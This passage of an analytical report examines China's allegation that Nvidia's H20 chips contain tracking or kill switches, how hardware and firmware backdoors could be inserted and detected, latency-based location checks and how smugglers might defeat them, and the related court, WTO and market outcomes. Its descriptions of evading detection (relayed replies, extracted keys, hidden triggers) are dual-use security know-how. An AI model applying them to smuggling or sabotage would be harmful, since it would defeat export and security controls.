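| Supply could be cut off | Export rules and earlier cut-offs | A substitute supplier or a large enough stock | Almost everyone, because governments publish most of it |

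The risk of a supply cut-off is the easiest to establish, since the United States cut off ZTE, Huawei and buyers of the H20 by official order. Almost nobody outside Nvidia could check the CAC's allegations of tracking and remote shutdown.

Outsiders can also do much to test claims about where chips have gone. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. It needed no access to a chip or to secret intelligence.

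The best evidence of compulsion is an order that a company has contested in public. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. The dispute shows that American officials do try to make companies weaken their own products and that a company can resist, but not how many others complied quietly. No comparable public case exists of a Chinese company fighting its government over a secret order. This fits the Western suspicion that Chinese companies cannot fight secret orders, but it does not prove that Beijing has issued any.

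Even an accuser who finds a hidden function still has to show what it was for. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods reported a secret key that could bypass the protections on a chip sold by Actel, an American company, for military and other uses. Actel's parent company, Microsemi, denied that it had designed a way to defeat customers' security, and described an internal test facility. Some news reports blamed China, though the researchers had no evidence for this. The laboratory work was good and the function was real, but the public still can't tell whether it was a backdoor or a leftover tool for testing chips at the factory.

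### Where a backdoor could sit

Someone could add a backdoor at four main stages, and the stage determines who could have done it and who could find it.

The first opportunity to tamper with a chip is during its design. Engineers describe the chip's circuits in code, buy some ready-made circuit designs from other companies, and use software to turn the result into a layout. An insider at any of the companies involved could add a circuit, and every chip made from the layout would contain it. Such a circuit could be very small. Ansari describes a proposed off-switch made of blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so even 10,000 of these blocks would use less than 1 percent of them.

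A foundry receives the finished layout as a file and could alter it before printing the chips, and Nvidia might not know. But Nvidia's foundry is in Taiwan, so if the American government wanted a backdoor, it would more plausibly add one at the design stage, where it would need help only from an American company. After manufacture, a packaging plant or shipping agent could add a component to the circuit board.

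Firmware is the software that runs on the small control processors inside a chip. Nvidia's recent chips run essential firmware only if it carries Nvidia's cryptographic signature. This stops hackers from loading their own version, but it also stops customers who distrust Nvidia's firmware from replacing it.

The server's operating system controls the chip through the driver, a program with wide privileges on that server. Nvidia published the source code for the central part of its Linux driver in 2022 but has not done so for the firmware that the driver loads.

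As with Huawei's network equipment, a later update could compromise a chip without any change to its hardware. A data centre could refuse all updates, but known flaws would then stay unfixed.

### What the detection methods find

#### Imaging

The most direct method is to grind a chip down layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues in Bochum, Germany, published a test of it. One team made 40 small changes to the layouts of four chips, and another team looked for them in the finished chips and found 37. The three it missed were all on the most advanced of the four, a 28-nanometre chip. The method also raised some 500 false alarms among about 1.5 million of the small building blocks of such circuits.

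The result is encouraging for a company checking its foundry's work, but it does not easily apply to a modern AI chip. The features on Nvidia's chips are much finer than those on the chip where the misses occurred. At the same error rate, inspecting a billion building blocks would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. The inspectors also needed the original layout, which Nvidia has no reason to give a Chinese regulator.

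An attacker can also alter a chip without adding anything visible. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that changing the chemical treatment of a few existing transistors could weaken a chip's random-number generator, and so the secret keys made with it. The altered circuit looked the same in ordinary images and still passed the standard tests of randomness. A year later, a Japanese team led by Takeshi Sugawara reported that an electron microscope could reveal such changes if inspectors prepared the sample differently and knew what to look for.

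#### Comparison with a trusted sample

Inspectors who lack the layout can compare a suspect chip with one they trust. This works well for detecting tampering by a middleman. Chinese officials could, for example, compare an H200 from the stock in Hong Kong with one from the grey market, and a difference would suggest that someone tampered with a chip along the route. If Nvidia had put a kill switch into the design, however, both chips would contain it and the comparison would not reveal it.

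#### Power and timing

An extra circuit in a chip draws a little current and slows some signals slightly. In 2007 Dakshi Agrawal of IBM and colleagues used simulated power measurements to detect added circuits a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the chip. A year later Yier Jin and Yiorgos Makris used signal delays instead. They detected every added circuit that directly altered the chip's signals, but were much less successful with those that only leaked information.

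One 40,000-transistor block of the off-switch that Ansari describes would be about a two-millionth of an H100, far below what Agrawal's team could detect. All 10,000 blocks together would be about one two-hundredth, which an inspector might well notice, but only with a clean H100 for comparison. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with an even smaller backdoor, about the size of a single logic gate. It slowly collected charge from a neighbouring wire and, once full, gave an ordinary program control of the machine. An attacker triggered it by running an unusual sequence of instructions, so normal testing was very unlikely to set it off.

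#### Code review

Reviewers can read firmware and drivers if the maker supplies the source code, and they can then check that the code matches the product. Britain's inspectors took years to do this for a handful of Huawei products. Even the maker can miss a backdoor in its own code. In December 2015 the American network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which it had been selling with that code for at least two years. One part of the code was a master password disguised as an ordinary debugging message. After Juniper released a corrected version, outsiders found the password within days by comparing the two versions.

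Automatic scanning is faster, but it often flags careless mistakes as possible backdoors. In 2019 the American company Finite State scanned nearly 10,000 Huawei firmware files and reported that 55 percent contained at least one potential backdoor. The company counted default passwords and built-in keys, which could be backdoors but are also common mistakes. The report was good evidence that the firmware had vulnerabilities but only weak evidence that they were deliberate.

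Reading the public code may not be enough either. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. Partly by luck, he traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression program that many Linux systems use. The attacker had put the script that activated the backdoor only in the packaged release, not in the public source code.

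#### Network monitoring

A device that reports its location or waits for a shutdown command has to communicate, so its owner can record the traffic. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky detected an attack on its employees' iPhones this way, but the attackers had been active since 2019, about four years earlier. They had used an undocumented function in Apple's chips, and Kaspersky could not tell whether Apple had meant it for testing or left it in by mistake. Russia's security service nonetheless accused Apple of working with the NSA, which Apple denied.

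Malicious traffic can also look normal. In 2020, hackers put a backdoor into updates from the American software company SolarWinds. It waited up to two weeks and then imitated the program's normal messages. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and nobody publicly reported the backdoor for roughly nine months.

AI data centres can protect themselves better than most network owners because they can run chips on an isolated network, where remote commands cannot reach them. But a chip could be built to stop unless it regularly receives permission, and isolation would then trigger the shutdown. This kind of switch is easy to test for. If an H20 has run for a year in a sealed room, it does not need permission more than once a year. Chinese operators could have run this test on chips they already owned, but no Chinese agency has published one.

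### Why absence is harder to prove

One example is enough to prove that a chip has a kill switch. If the CAC had found a kill switch in the H20, it could have published the steps for triggering it, and any laboratory with an H20 could have repeated them within days. Nvidia cannot prove the absence of a kill switch this way, because it would have to show that no sequence of inputs shuts down any chip under any future version of the software.

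If a hidden switch in a chip responds only to a secret 128-bit number, random testing will almost certainly miss it. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about ten billion billion years. A random test that finds nothing is therefore very little evidence that the chip has no such switch.

Inspectors can image only a sample of a shipment, because imaging destroys the chip. If 1 percent of the chips have been altered, inspectors have to take apart about 300 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. At $27,000 for an H200, that costs about $8 million. If only one chip in 10,000 has been altered, they need about 30,000 chips, at a cost of about $800 million.

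The longest-running dispute over an alleged implant began in October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spy chips on server boards made for Supermicro, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. All three companies denied it in unusually specific terms, and outside investigators hired by Supermicro examined current and older boards and found nothing. Bloomberg stood by the story and repeated its central claim in 2021. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips in eight years, which is a strong reason to doubt the story. Still, the investigators could rule out implants only on the boards they examined.

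A search that finds no backdoor is therefore informative only to the extent that it was likely to find one if it existed. A vendor can improve the chance of finding one by opening its code, letting customers control updates and allowing independent laboratories to publish what they find. Ansari recommends a similar standard for governance hardware, under which tampering should leave traces that inspectors can detect, since no design is certain to prevent it. The standard would help most against outsiders, because a designer who builds in a backdoor from the start leaves no traces of tampering.

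### Locating a chip by how fast it answers

Claims about where a chip is have a technical test that can exclude a location. It relies on the fact that no message travels faster than light, which covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass fibre. The test works as follows:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it.
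3. The landmark checks the signature against the maker's records and measures how long the reply took.
4. It works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered, there and back, in that time.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore sends a message to a chip whose owner says it is in Kuala Lumpur, a little over 300 kilometres away, and the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds. Light in fibre covers 1,600 kilometres in that time, there and back, so the chip is at most 800 kilometres from Singapore. No part of mainland China is that close. The round trip to a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds, and longer in practice because real cables do not run in a straight line.

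The calculation gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. Signing the message and passing it through network equipment took some of the 8 milliseconds, so the chip is probably much closer. A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, because one in Kuala Lumpur with a bad connection might also take 40 milliseconds. Someone trying to cheat could use a radio link instead of glass fibre, as some financial traders do, and send signals at close to 300,000 kilometres a second. An 8-millisecond reply would still have to come from within 1,200 kilometres, and the minimum reply time from Shanghai would fall to about 25 milliseconds.

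The harder problem is deciding how slow a reply to accept. Replies often arrive late even from chips that are where their owners say they are, so a verifier who insists on 8 milliseconds will wrongly accuse some owners. But *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) calculates that each extra millisecond of tolerance gives a cheat about 100 more kilometres in which to hide a chip. A verifier in Singapore who accepted anything under 40 milliseconds would accept a chip in Shanghai that had an excellent connection. The paper, by engineers at Texas A&M University, proposes putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, so that the timed message no longer passes through the owner's server. In simulations of this design, the verifier rejected every reply that an attacker relayed from 300 kilometres away. With ordinary 5G service, it rejected every relayed reply only once the attacker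 was 2,000 kilometres away.

#### What the test assumes about the key

The reply proves only that something holding the chip's key is near Singapore. If a smuggler extracts the key from a chip in Shanghai and copies it onto a small computer in Singapore, the computer will pass the test while the chip works in China. The method therefore works only if the maker stored a different key in each chip and kept its own copies and records safe, and if nobody can read a key out of the silicon. Someone with time and a well-equipped laboratory might extract the key from one chip, but doing so for thousands would be slow and expensive.

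The landmark needs protection as well, since anyone who controls it can report false times. The test works only if the owner switches the chip on and connects it, so it can't check a chip that is still in its crate. Trackers like those American agencies hid in some server shipments can be used at that stage.

#### Other ways to check

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares several checks that BIS could have in place within about a year. It rates how well each would work and considers who could carry it out.

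| Check | Rated effectiveness | Who could run it | How a smuggler could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | BIS, the exporter or an auditor | Forged papers |
| Inspection on site | High | BIS or an auditor | Dummy servers with real labels |
| Remote video | Medium | BIS or an auditor | Staged or AI-generated pictures |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | BIS or an auditor picks the chip, and the owner ships it | Swapped serial numbers |
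| Timing the chip's replies | High | The chip's maker runs the landmarks, and BIS asks for checks | Relays, stolen keys or a compromised landmark |

Asking owners to return a chip is the least familiar idea and perhaps the most practical. BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner a day or two to send that chip to a nearby American embassy. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would be very hard to get to Kuala Lumpur in time. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in one American study of 1,056 chips.

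Timing checks cost less than inspections. The cited estimates are under $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Under the proposal, timing checks would come first, and visits would follow when a result looks odd. The auditors would need official accreditation, and no system for that exists yet.

All these checks serve the government that controls the chip's export, but they are much less useful to the buyer's government. A Chinese regulator could run the same timing test on a server in Shanghai, but it would learn only the chip's location.

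### Nvidia's software and China's allegation

Nvidia's own location software is important evidence about the CAC's complaint. Nvidia had been demonstrating the optional program privately for some months before it became public in December 2025, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). The software uses the chips' confidential computing functions, which keep work encrypted even from the server's owner. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it works on the principle described above, with Nvidia's own servers as the landmarks, and Blackwell is the first chip to get it.

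Nvidia is making its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for foreign companies that rent out its chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). That is under 2 percent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate, Nvidia's chief executive presented the tool as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but added that no company could stop smuggling by itself.

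According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence free as an open-source project, so a customer can read the code. The customer also installs it, which Rajaraman and colleagues consider a weakness because an operator who installs a program can also remove it. A smuggler would not run it, though a cloud company that suddenly stopped reporting would draw attention.

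In November 2026, Bill Foster said Nvidia had told him privately that it could build the location checks in his bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). He did not claim that Nvidia had admitted it already knew where its chips were. His account is second-hand and he wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia itself has said nearly as much. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes the company as calling location checks in software "technically feasible to develop". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, citing Reuters, reports that Alphabet uses something similar to track the AI chips in its own data centres.

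Whether any of this supports China's allegation depends partly on the version of the allegation. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that the chips "have location tracking" and that Nvidia could shut them down. In Xinhua's English version, the CAC said only that these technologies "have matured".

The weaker version of the tracking claim is fairly well supported. Researchers have built a working prototype of a location check on the H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H20 and contains the necessary key, so a Chinese official could reasonably say that the H20 left the factory with most of what such a check requires. The stronger version, that the H20 was already reporting its position in July 2025, has no public support. The chip does not contact a landmark unless someone installs software for that purpose and connects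 the chip. The key's documented function lets customers check that a chip is genuine, and it is not a backdoor because it is documented and the owner can leave it off.

Knowing where a chip is does not let anyone switch it off, but the Texas A&M engineers propose combining location checks with a shutdown mechanism. Each time a chip passes the check, it receives a short lease to keep working. It halts when the lease runs out, and cutting its radio link only makes it halt sooner. The engineers have simulated parts of this but have not put it in a product. Their openly published proposal, meant for chips like Nvidia's, fully describes what the CAC said it feared.

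The CAC could test the tracking claim by recording everything an H20 server sends over several months with no optional software installed. A single unexplained message to an American address would have been much stronger evidence than the word of unnamed experts. If the CAC ran such a test and found nothing, it had no reason to announce the result.

### What courts and trade panels examined

Lawsuits could settle some of these disputes, because judges can order a party to disclose evidence that the public will never see. But most of the judges involved have asked only whether the government had the power to act on its suspicions, not whether those suspicions were correct.

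#### Huawei against the FCC

In November 2019 the FCC barred carriers from spending federal telecom subsidies on equipment from companies it considered a national security threat, and provisionally named Huawei and ZTE. Huawei sued. In June 2021 a federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld the rule, finding that Congress had given the FCC the authority to make it and that the FCC had reasonably weighed the costs.

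The court did not decide whether Huawei was a threat. It found the company's objection to its provisional designation premature, and the FCC's final designation in 2020 was not part of the case. Huawei had already lost a separate suit in Texas against section 889, the ban on federal purchases. The judge held that Congress could choose what the government buys and was not punishing the company, so he did not need to rule on the allegations.

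American judges sometimes examine security claims more closely. In January 2021 the Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, which would have forced American investors to sell its shares. A federal judge in Washington suspended the decision that March because the evidence was weak. The department had relied largely on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI, and on an official award to its founder that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had also received. It dropped the listing two months later. The case differed from Huawei's mainly because the statute on military companies required the department to establish a fact about Xiaomi's ties, whereas the FCC had only to justify a general rule about risk.

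#### Sweden

In October 2020, Sweden's telecom regulator, PTS, made excluding Huawei and ZTE a condition of its 5G licences. Operators had until the start of 2025 to remove the two companies' existing equipment. Huawei won a temporary suspension, but a higher court lifted it in December, and the auction went ahead the next month. The administrative court in Stockholm rejected Huawei's main case in June 2021, and an appeal court upheld the ruling a year later.

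The Swedish judges considered whether the measure was justified and proportionate, so they came closer to reviewing its substance than the New Orleans court had. But they relied on the security police and the armed forces to assess the danger, reasoning that only those two bodies together had a full picture of the threats to Sweden. Huawei's argument that nobody had shown any wrongdoing carried little weight because the licence condition rested on what China might make the company do, and a court can accept that reasoning without evidence of a faulty device. In 2022 Huawei also began arbitration against Sweden under an investment treaty, where the arbitrators owe less deference to Swedish agencies.

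#### The World Trade Organization

In certain circumstances, such as a war or another emergency in international relations, World Trade Organization rules let a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States maintains that each government alone judges whether the exception applies, which would leave a dispute panel nothing to examine.

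The panels have disagreed. In 2019, in a case Ukraine brought over Russia's limits on goods crossing its territory, a panel ruled that it had the authority to decide whether an emergency existed. It also required a government to state its security interest in good faith and show that the measure could plausibly be related to that interest. Russia easily met these requirements because of its conflict with Ukraine.

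Saudi Arabia's security claim succeeded only in part the following year, in a dispute with Qatar. The panel accepted that cutting off dealings with Qatar could explain why a Qatari broadcaster was unable to hire Saudi lawyers. It saw no connection between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes.

In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs and its labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong. They found that neither measure responded to an emergency serious enough to qualify for the security exception. The United States rejected the reasoning and appealed. The appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so the appeals blocked the rulings from taking effect.

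A panel applying the plausibility test would reject a crude pretext, such as a security ban on imported chili sauce, but probably not a well-chosen one, because restrictions on network equipment or AI chips always have some plausible connection with security. The panel would need to decide only whether China could have been protecting itself from a kill switch in the H20, not whether the chip contained one. The emergency requirement is a bigger obstacle for both countries, because tension over trade may not be enough to meet it. The United States could try to defend its chip controls under another part of the exception, which covers goods that supply a military establishment and requires no emergency.

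China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, but by 2025 it had not asked for a panel. An American complaint about China's treatment of the H20 would be hard to prove. A complaining country has to show that a measure exists and exactly what it requires, and Chinese officials gave most of their instructions on Nvidia's chips privately, to companies with strong reasons not to testify.

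## How security claims split markets: telecom and AI chips compared

The table below answers the five questions for each of the main telecom and chip cases.

| Case | Allegation | Published evidence | Who could check it | Measure | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE in the United States, from 2012 | Beijing could give the companies orders | Some internal documents, with the intelligence kept secret | Officials with clearance | Federal purchasing ban, Entity List, removal from rural networks | Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung |
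| Huawei in Australia, 2018 | Beijing could give it orders, and no technical control would help enough | A legal and engineering argument | Anyone for the law, only the government for its engineering study | Exclusion from 5G | Ericsson, Nokia |
| Huawei in Britain, to 2020 | Poor engineering, Chinese law, and later products too hard to inspect | Detailed yearly reports on flaws | Inspectors in Banbury | Ban on new 5G purchases, removal by the end of 2027 | Ericsson, Nokia |
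| Ericsson and Nokia in China, from 2020 | None published | None | The CAC | Long reviews, lost tenders | Huawei, ZTE |
| Micron in China, 2023 | "Serious network security risks" | None | The CAC and its partner agencies | Ban on new purchases for critical infrastructure | Samsung, SK Hynix, later Chinese makers |
| Nvidia's H20 in China, 2025 | Tracking and remote shutdown | Remarks by American politicians and unnamed experts | Nvidia, and in part any laboratory with the chip | Summons, private guidance to buyers | Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers |
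| Nvidia's H200, American side, 2026 | Military use in China | General arguments about computing power | American officials | Licences with conditions, 25 percent duty | The US Treasury, Nvidia to a small extent |
| Nvidia's H200, Chinese side, 2026 | None published | None | Nobody | Imports held in Hong Kong | Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers |
| Huawei's Ascend, 2025 | Made in breach of American export controls | A TSMC die in a Huawei processor | Teardown laboratories, factories with records | Warning to buyers worldwide | Nvidia, AMD |
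| Smuggled Nvidia chips, 2025–2026 | Fraud and illegal export | Indictments and a guilty plea | Courts | Prosecutions, wider licence rules | No obvious company |

Published evidence had little effect on how severe a measure was. Britain published the most evidence, and let operators keep buying from Huawei while it did so. Ericsson and Nokia lost most of their Chinese sales without facing any allegation they could answer. Chinese companies gained from every Chinese measure, though South Korean companies gained first from the one against Micron. The American, Australian and British measures against Huawei mainly helped Swedish, Finnish and South Korean companies.

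### From a warning to separate markets

A government can issue an official warning with little effort, without a new law or proof, and still move a market because of how buyers calculate costs. Suppose an operator can build a network for $80 million with Huawei equipment or for $100 million with a rival's. If a later ban would force it to start again with the rival, the expected cost of choosing Huawei is $80 million plus $100 million times the chance of a ban. Huawei becomes the more expensive choice once the operator puts that chance above 20 percent. This calculation leaves out compensation and the years of use before a ban. The warning can work even if the operator doubts the allegation, as long as it believes the government might act on it.

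Lenders and suppliers reason the same way. After BIS restricted rented compute in November 2026, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, according to *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). It also cites an analyst who said that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. The rule allows licences and does not cover every customer in the region.

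Procurement rules then make caution mandatory for some buyers. Governments find these rules easy to defend, because a state can choose its own suppliers without proving anything against the ones it rejects. A purchasing ban doesn't determine who gets the orders, but the state can guarantee demand for domestic suppliers, for example by requiring Chinese chips in state-funded data centres or paying part of the electricity bill for those who use them. Guaranteed orders let a chipmaker pay for factories and engineers, so its products improve and buyers lose less by going without the excluded suppliers.

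The other state may respond with its own security claim. China did so about eleven weeks after BIS warned buyers about Ascend chips, when the CAC summoned Nvidia over the H20. Swedish and Finnish telecom suppliers faced something similar in China, though China made no public security claim against them. Tommi Uitto, the former head of Nokia's mobile networks business, said in September 2025 that "we are going to be excluded from China for national security reasons", as quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *China’s telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson*.

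| Case | Official warning | Cautious buyers | Procurement rules | Guaranteed domestic demand | Counter-claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE in the United States | 2012 | Large carriers bought little | 2018 | No | Possibly Micron, 2023 |
| Huawei in Britain and the EU | Yes | Some, but many German operators kept buying | National rules from 2020, no binding EU rule | No | Reviews of Ericsson and Nokia, without a published claim |
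| Ericsson and Nokia in China | None public | State-owned operators | Security reviews | In practice, through tenders | Not applicable |
| Micron in China | March 2023 | Yes, beyond those the order covered | May 2023 | Not for memory chips specifically | No |
| Huawei's Ascend abroad | May 2025 | Malaysia withdrew its support | No | No | H20 allegation, July 2025 |
| Nvidia in China | July 2025 | Yes, after private instructions | November 2025 | Yes | Not so far |

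Only Nvidia's exclusion from China clearly reached the stage of guaranteed demand, and it did not follow the order in the table. Chinese planners were steering data centres away from the H20 on energy grounds four months before the CAC mentioned a backdoor, and the goal of a national chip industry dates from 2014. When support for domestic suppliers comes before the security warning, the industrial motive clearly came first. A security motive can still develop later, and in this case American politicians gave Beijing one by proposing tracking devices.

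Security warnings do not always lead to restrictions. All member states had the same EU toolbox, but by January 2026, six years after its release, only about half had restricted Huawei.

### Three explanations

#### Securitisation

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of *securitisation* in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts that the threat justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Without that acceptance, the speech is only an attempt at securitisation. The theory examines who spoke, who listened and what the speaker could then do, and sets aside whether the threat is real.

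This explains Europe's uneven record fairly well. Officials in Brussels made the same case everywhere, but governments with cheap Huawei networks and large exports to China were less receptive than those that feared losing American intelligence. It also helps explain the progress of the American chip bills, because the last reluctant committee chairman agreed to support them after an unproven spying claim rather than documented smuggling.

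Securitisation theory is harder to apply to China, where the CAC does not need public consent. Its audience would have to be the companies it instructs, and they do not seem to have been persuaded, since they kept ordering Nvidia products and some bought H200 servers on the grey market. To the extent they obeyed, it was because the state could punish them. The theory also cannot distinguish sincere officials from cynical ones, since both make the same security claims.

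#### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes economic networks in which trade, finance and data tend to flow through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they called the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they called the chokepoint effect. Their main examples were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

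The American chip controls fit this account closely, because Washington used its authority over the technology behind almost every advanced chip against Huawei worldwide. Britain's reversal in July 2020 shows the effect most clearly, because the American rule changed Huawei's products in a country that had not found its own reason to ban them. The H200 licences also show the panopticon effect, since Chinese cloud companies have to supply lists of their remote customers.

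Farrell and Newman expected states that feared such treatment to insulate themselves or build their own networks. China's grading of processors by how much of the work is done domestically fits that expectation, which also helps explain the argument in Washington. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to depend on American chips, which would preserve the chokepoint, whereas tighter controls use the chokepoint now and give China a stronger reason to escape it. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argues that the controls have already backfired in this way. That is partly right, but China's plan to lead in chips predates the 2022 controls by eight years, so the controls probably sped up the effort more than they caused it.

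The theory fits the Micron case less well, because China controls no hub in the memory trade and instead used its size as a customer. In 2018 Australia feared that others would use leverage against it, and was not seeking leverage itself. The theory covers that fear, but Australia's decision depended more on how a 5G network works than on who was at the centre of world trade.

#### Plain protectionism

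The protectionist explanation is the simplest. A few producers gain a lot from shutting out a foreign rival, while many customers each lose a little, so the producers lobby harder and officials find a respectable reason for the ban. If protectionism were the main cause, bans would appear where a domestic company competed with the excluded one.

In telecom, the prediction that countries restrict foreign suppliers to protect their own producers is wrong for most of the countries. Australia, the United States and Britain restricted Huawei although none of them had a large radio network maker, and even Ericsson's head lobbied against the Swedish ban. The prediction holds for China, in both network equipment and AI chips.

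In their effect on chipmakers, American export controls look like the reverse of protectionism, since the H20 restriction alone cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in write-offs. They look more protective of American AI developers, which compete with Chinese ones and benefit from a rule that keeps chips scarce in China and puts American orders first. BIS can reply that keeping Chinese AI behind is the security purpose of the controls. Evidence about the policy's effects cannot settle whether it is protectionism or security policy, because both descriptions fit the same effects.

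### Tests that separate motives

#### Did the government trade the measure away?

A government that believes a danger is grave should be reluctant to trade exemptions for money or other concessions. Trump rescued ZTE during trade talks, Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to rare-earth magnets, and the US allowed H200 sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee. By contrast, Congress never offered to bargain away the ban on federal purchases of Huawei equipment, and Australia kept its 5G exclusion after a change of government in 2022.

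The test is good at detecting bargaining chips, but it is weaker evidence of whether a security claim is sincere. States often bargain over real dangers, as they do in arms control treaties. Magnets also go into fighter jets, so an official could sincerely think the exchange left the country safer. A government may also refuse to trade away a measure because it protects domestic chipmakers. China has not publicly offered to lift its purchasing ban on Micron, which is consistent with either a security or a protectionist motive.

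#### Did it consider a lesser measure?

Trying safeguards suggests that a government's security concern is real, because an official who wants a foreign company gone has no use for them. Britain tried inspection for almost ten years, Australian specialists tried to design controls before they gave up, and the American H200 rule consists almost entirely of safeguards. The evidence is weaker for the House committee in 2012, which dismissed testing without trying it.

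There is no public record of China trying to reduce the risk from the H20. Officials could have told data centres to run the chips on isolated networks and record their traffic, which would have been cheaper than giving them up. They may have considered this privately. The reported compromise on the H200 stopped short of giving up the chips, allowing limited purchases for training and favouring Chinese chips for inference.

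If Beijing's main fear is an American embargo, the obvious precaution is to stockpile chips. Chips already installed in Chinese data centres keep working when shipments stop, as older Nvidia processors have since 2022. Yet Beijing has kept out the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which would make a very large stockpile. A planner could defend this on security grounds by arguing that a stockpile lasts only a few years, and that filling the market with Nvidia chips would take away the orders Huawei needs to become a lasting alternative. This security argument requires the same policy that a protectionist would choose.

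#### Did it treat equally risky domestic products the same way?

This test works when the complaint is about the product. If Britain had excluded Huawei only because its code was careless, it would have had to inspect Ericsson and Nokia to the same standard, and no comparable public reports exist. China's review of Micron raises the same doubt, because the CAC announced no review of other foreign makers whose drives had the same known weakness. Foreign network suppliers in China also have to disclose much more than Chinese ones, according to heise's *China restricts use of Nokia and Ericsson in telecoms networks*, a German report on the Financial Times' findings.

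Exempting domestic products from a security restriction shows nothing about a government's motive when the concern is who can give the supplier orders. A Chinese official considers Huawei less risky than Ericsson, however many flaws its code contains, because Huawei answers to Beijing. An American official reasons the same way about Cisco. Products from third countries make a better comparison, and here the Western record is fairly consistent. Governments that excluded Huawei usually restricted ZTE as well, and they let in Samsung, which competes on price but comes from an ally.

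#### Did a local rival stand to gain?

Huawei and ZTE stood to gain from excluding Ericsson and Nokia, and Chinese chipmakers stood to gain from excluding Nvidia. Australia had no company that stood to gain from its ban on Huawei. But almost every large economy makes some part of a computer network, so a government that restricted suppliers only when no local company would benefit could rarely act. The size and timing of the gain also matter. China's ban on Micron helped South Korean companies first, so it was a poor tool of industrial policy and more plausibly retaliation.

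#### Where the tests give an answer

The tests point most clearly to a security motive in Australia, which had no rival to protect, looked for safeguards, paid more for its networks and did not bargain the measure away. Even there, they cannot rule out that Australia wanted to please Washington. The evidence for a security motive is weakest for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. Chinese regulators publicly alleged no fault in the chip when they told companies to stop testing it, soon after reportedly asking whether Chinese chips were good enough to replace it. That is industrial policy in the ordinary sense, though the regulators may have acted out of fear of an embargo.

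The four tests give no clear answer for the H20 and H200 in China, because reducing dependence on America and building up Huawei call for the same actions. They don't settle the American listing of Huawei either. Its purpose was probably to hold back a foreign champion, and whether that counts as security depends on what one thinks Huawei's success would have meant for American power. The tests also fail to identify retaliation, since a government that wants to punish another will pick a target that hurts, whether or not a domestic company benefits.

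### What happened to market shares

#### Telecom

Huawei's share of the worldwide telecom equipment market grew after the exclusions began. The research firm Dell'Oro put it at 28 percent in 2019 and 31 percent in 2020 (Wieland 2021, *Huawei cements pole position in 2020 supplier rankings*). Dell'Oro put it at 31 percent again in the first half of 2025.

China's huge home market raises that number, so the share outside China is more informative. In 2021, Ericsson and Nokia each had about 20 percent there, and Huawei had 18 percent, according to TelecomTV's *$100 billion telecom equipment market grew 7% in 2021* (2022). By the first half of 2025, Huawei led with 21 percent, followed by Nokia with 17 and Ericsson with 16, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*. In the first half of 2026, Ericsson and Nokia lost roughly three more points combined,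 while Huawei gained, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026).

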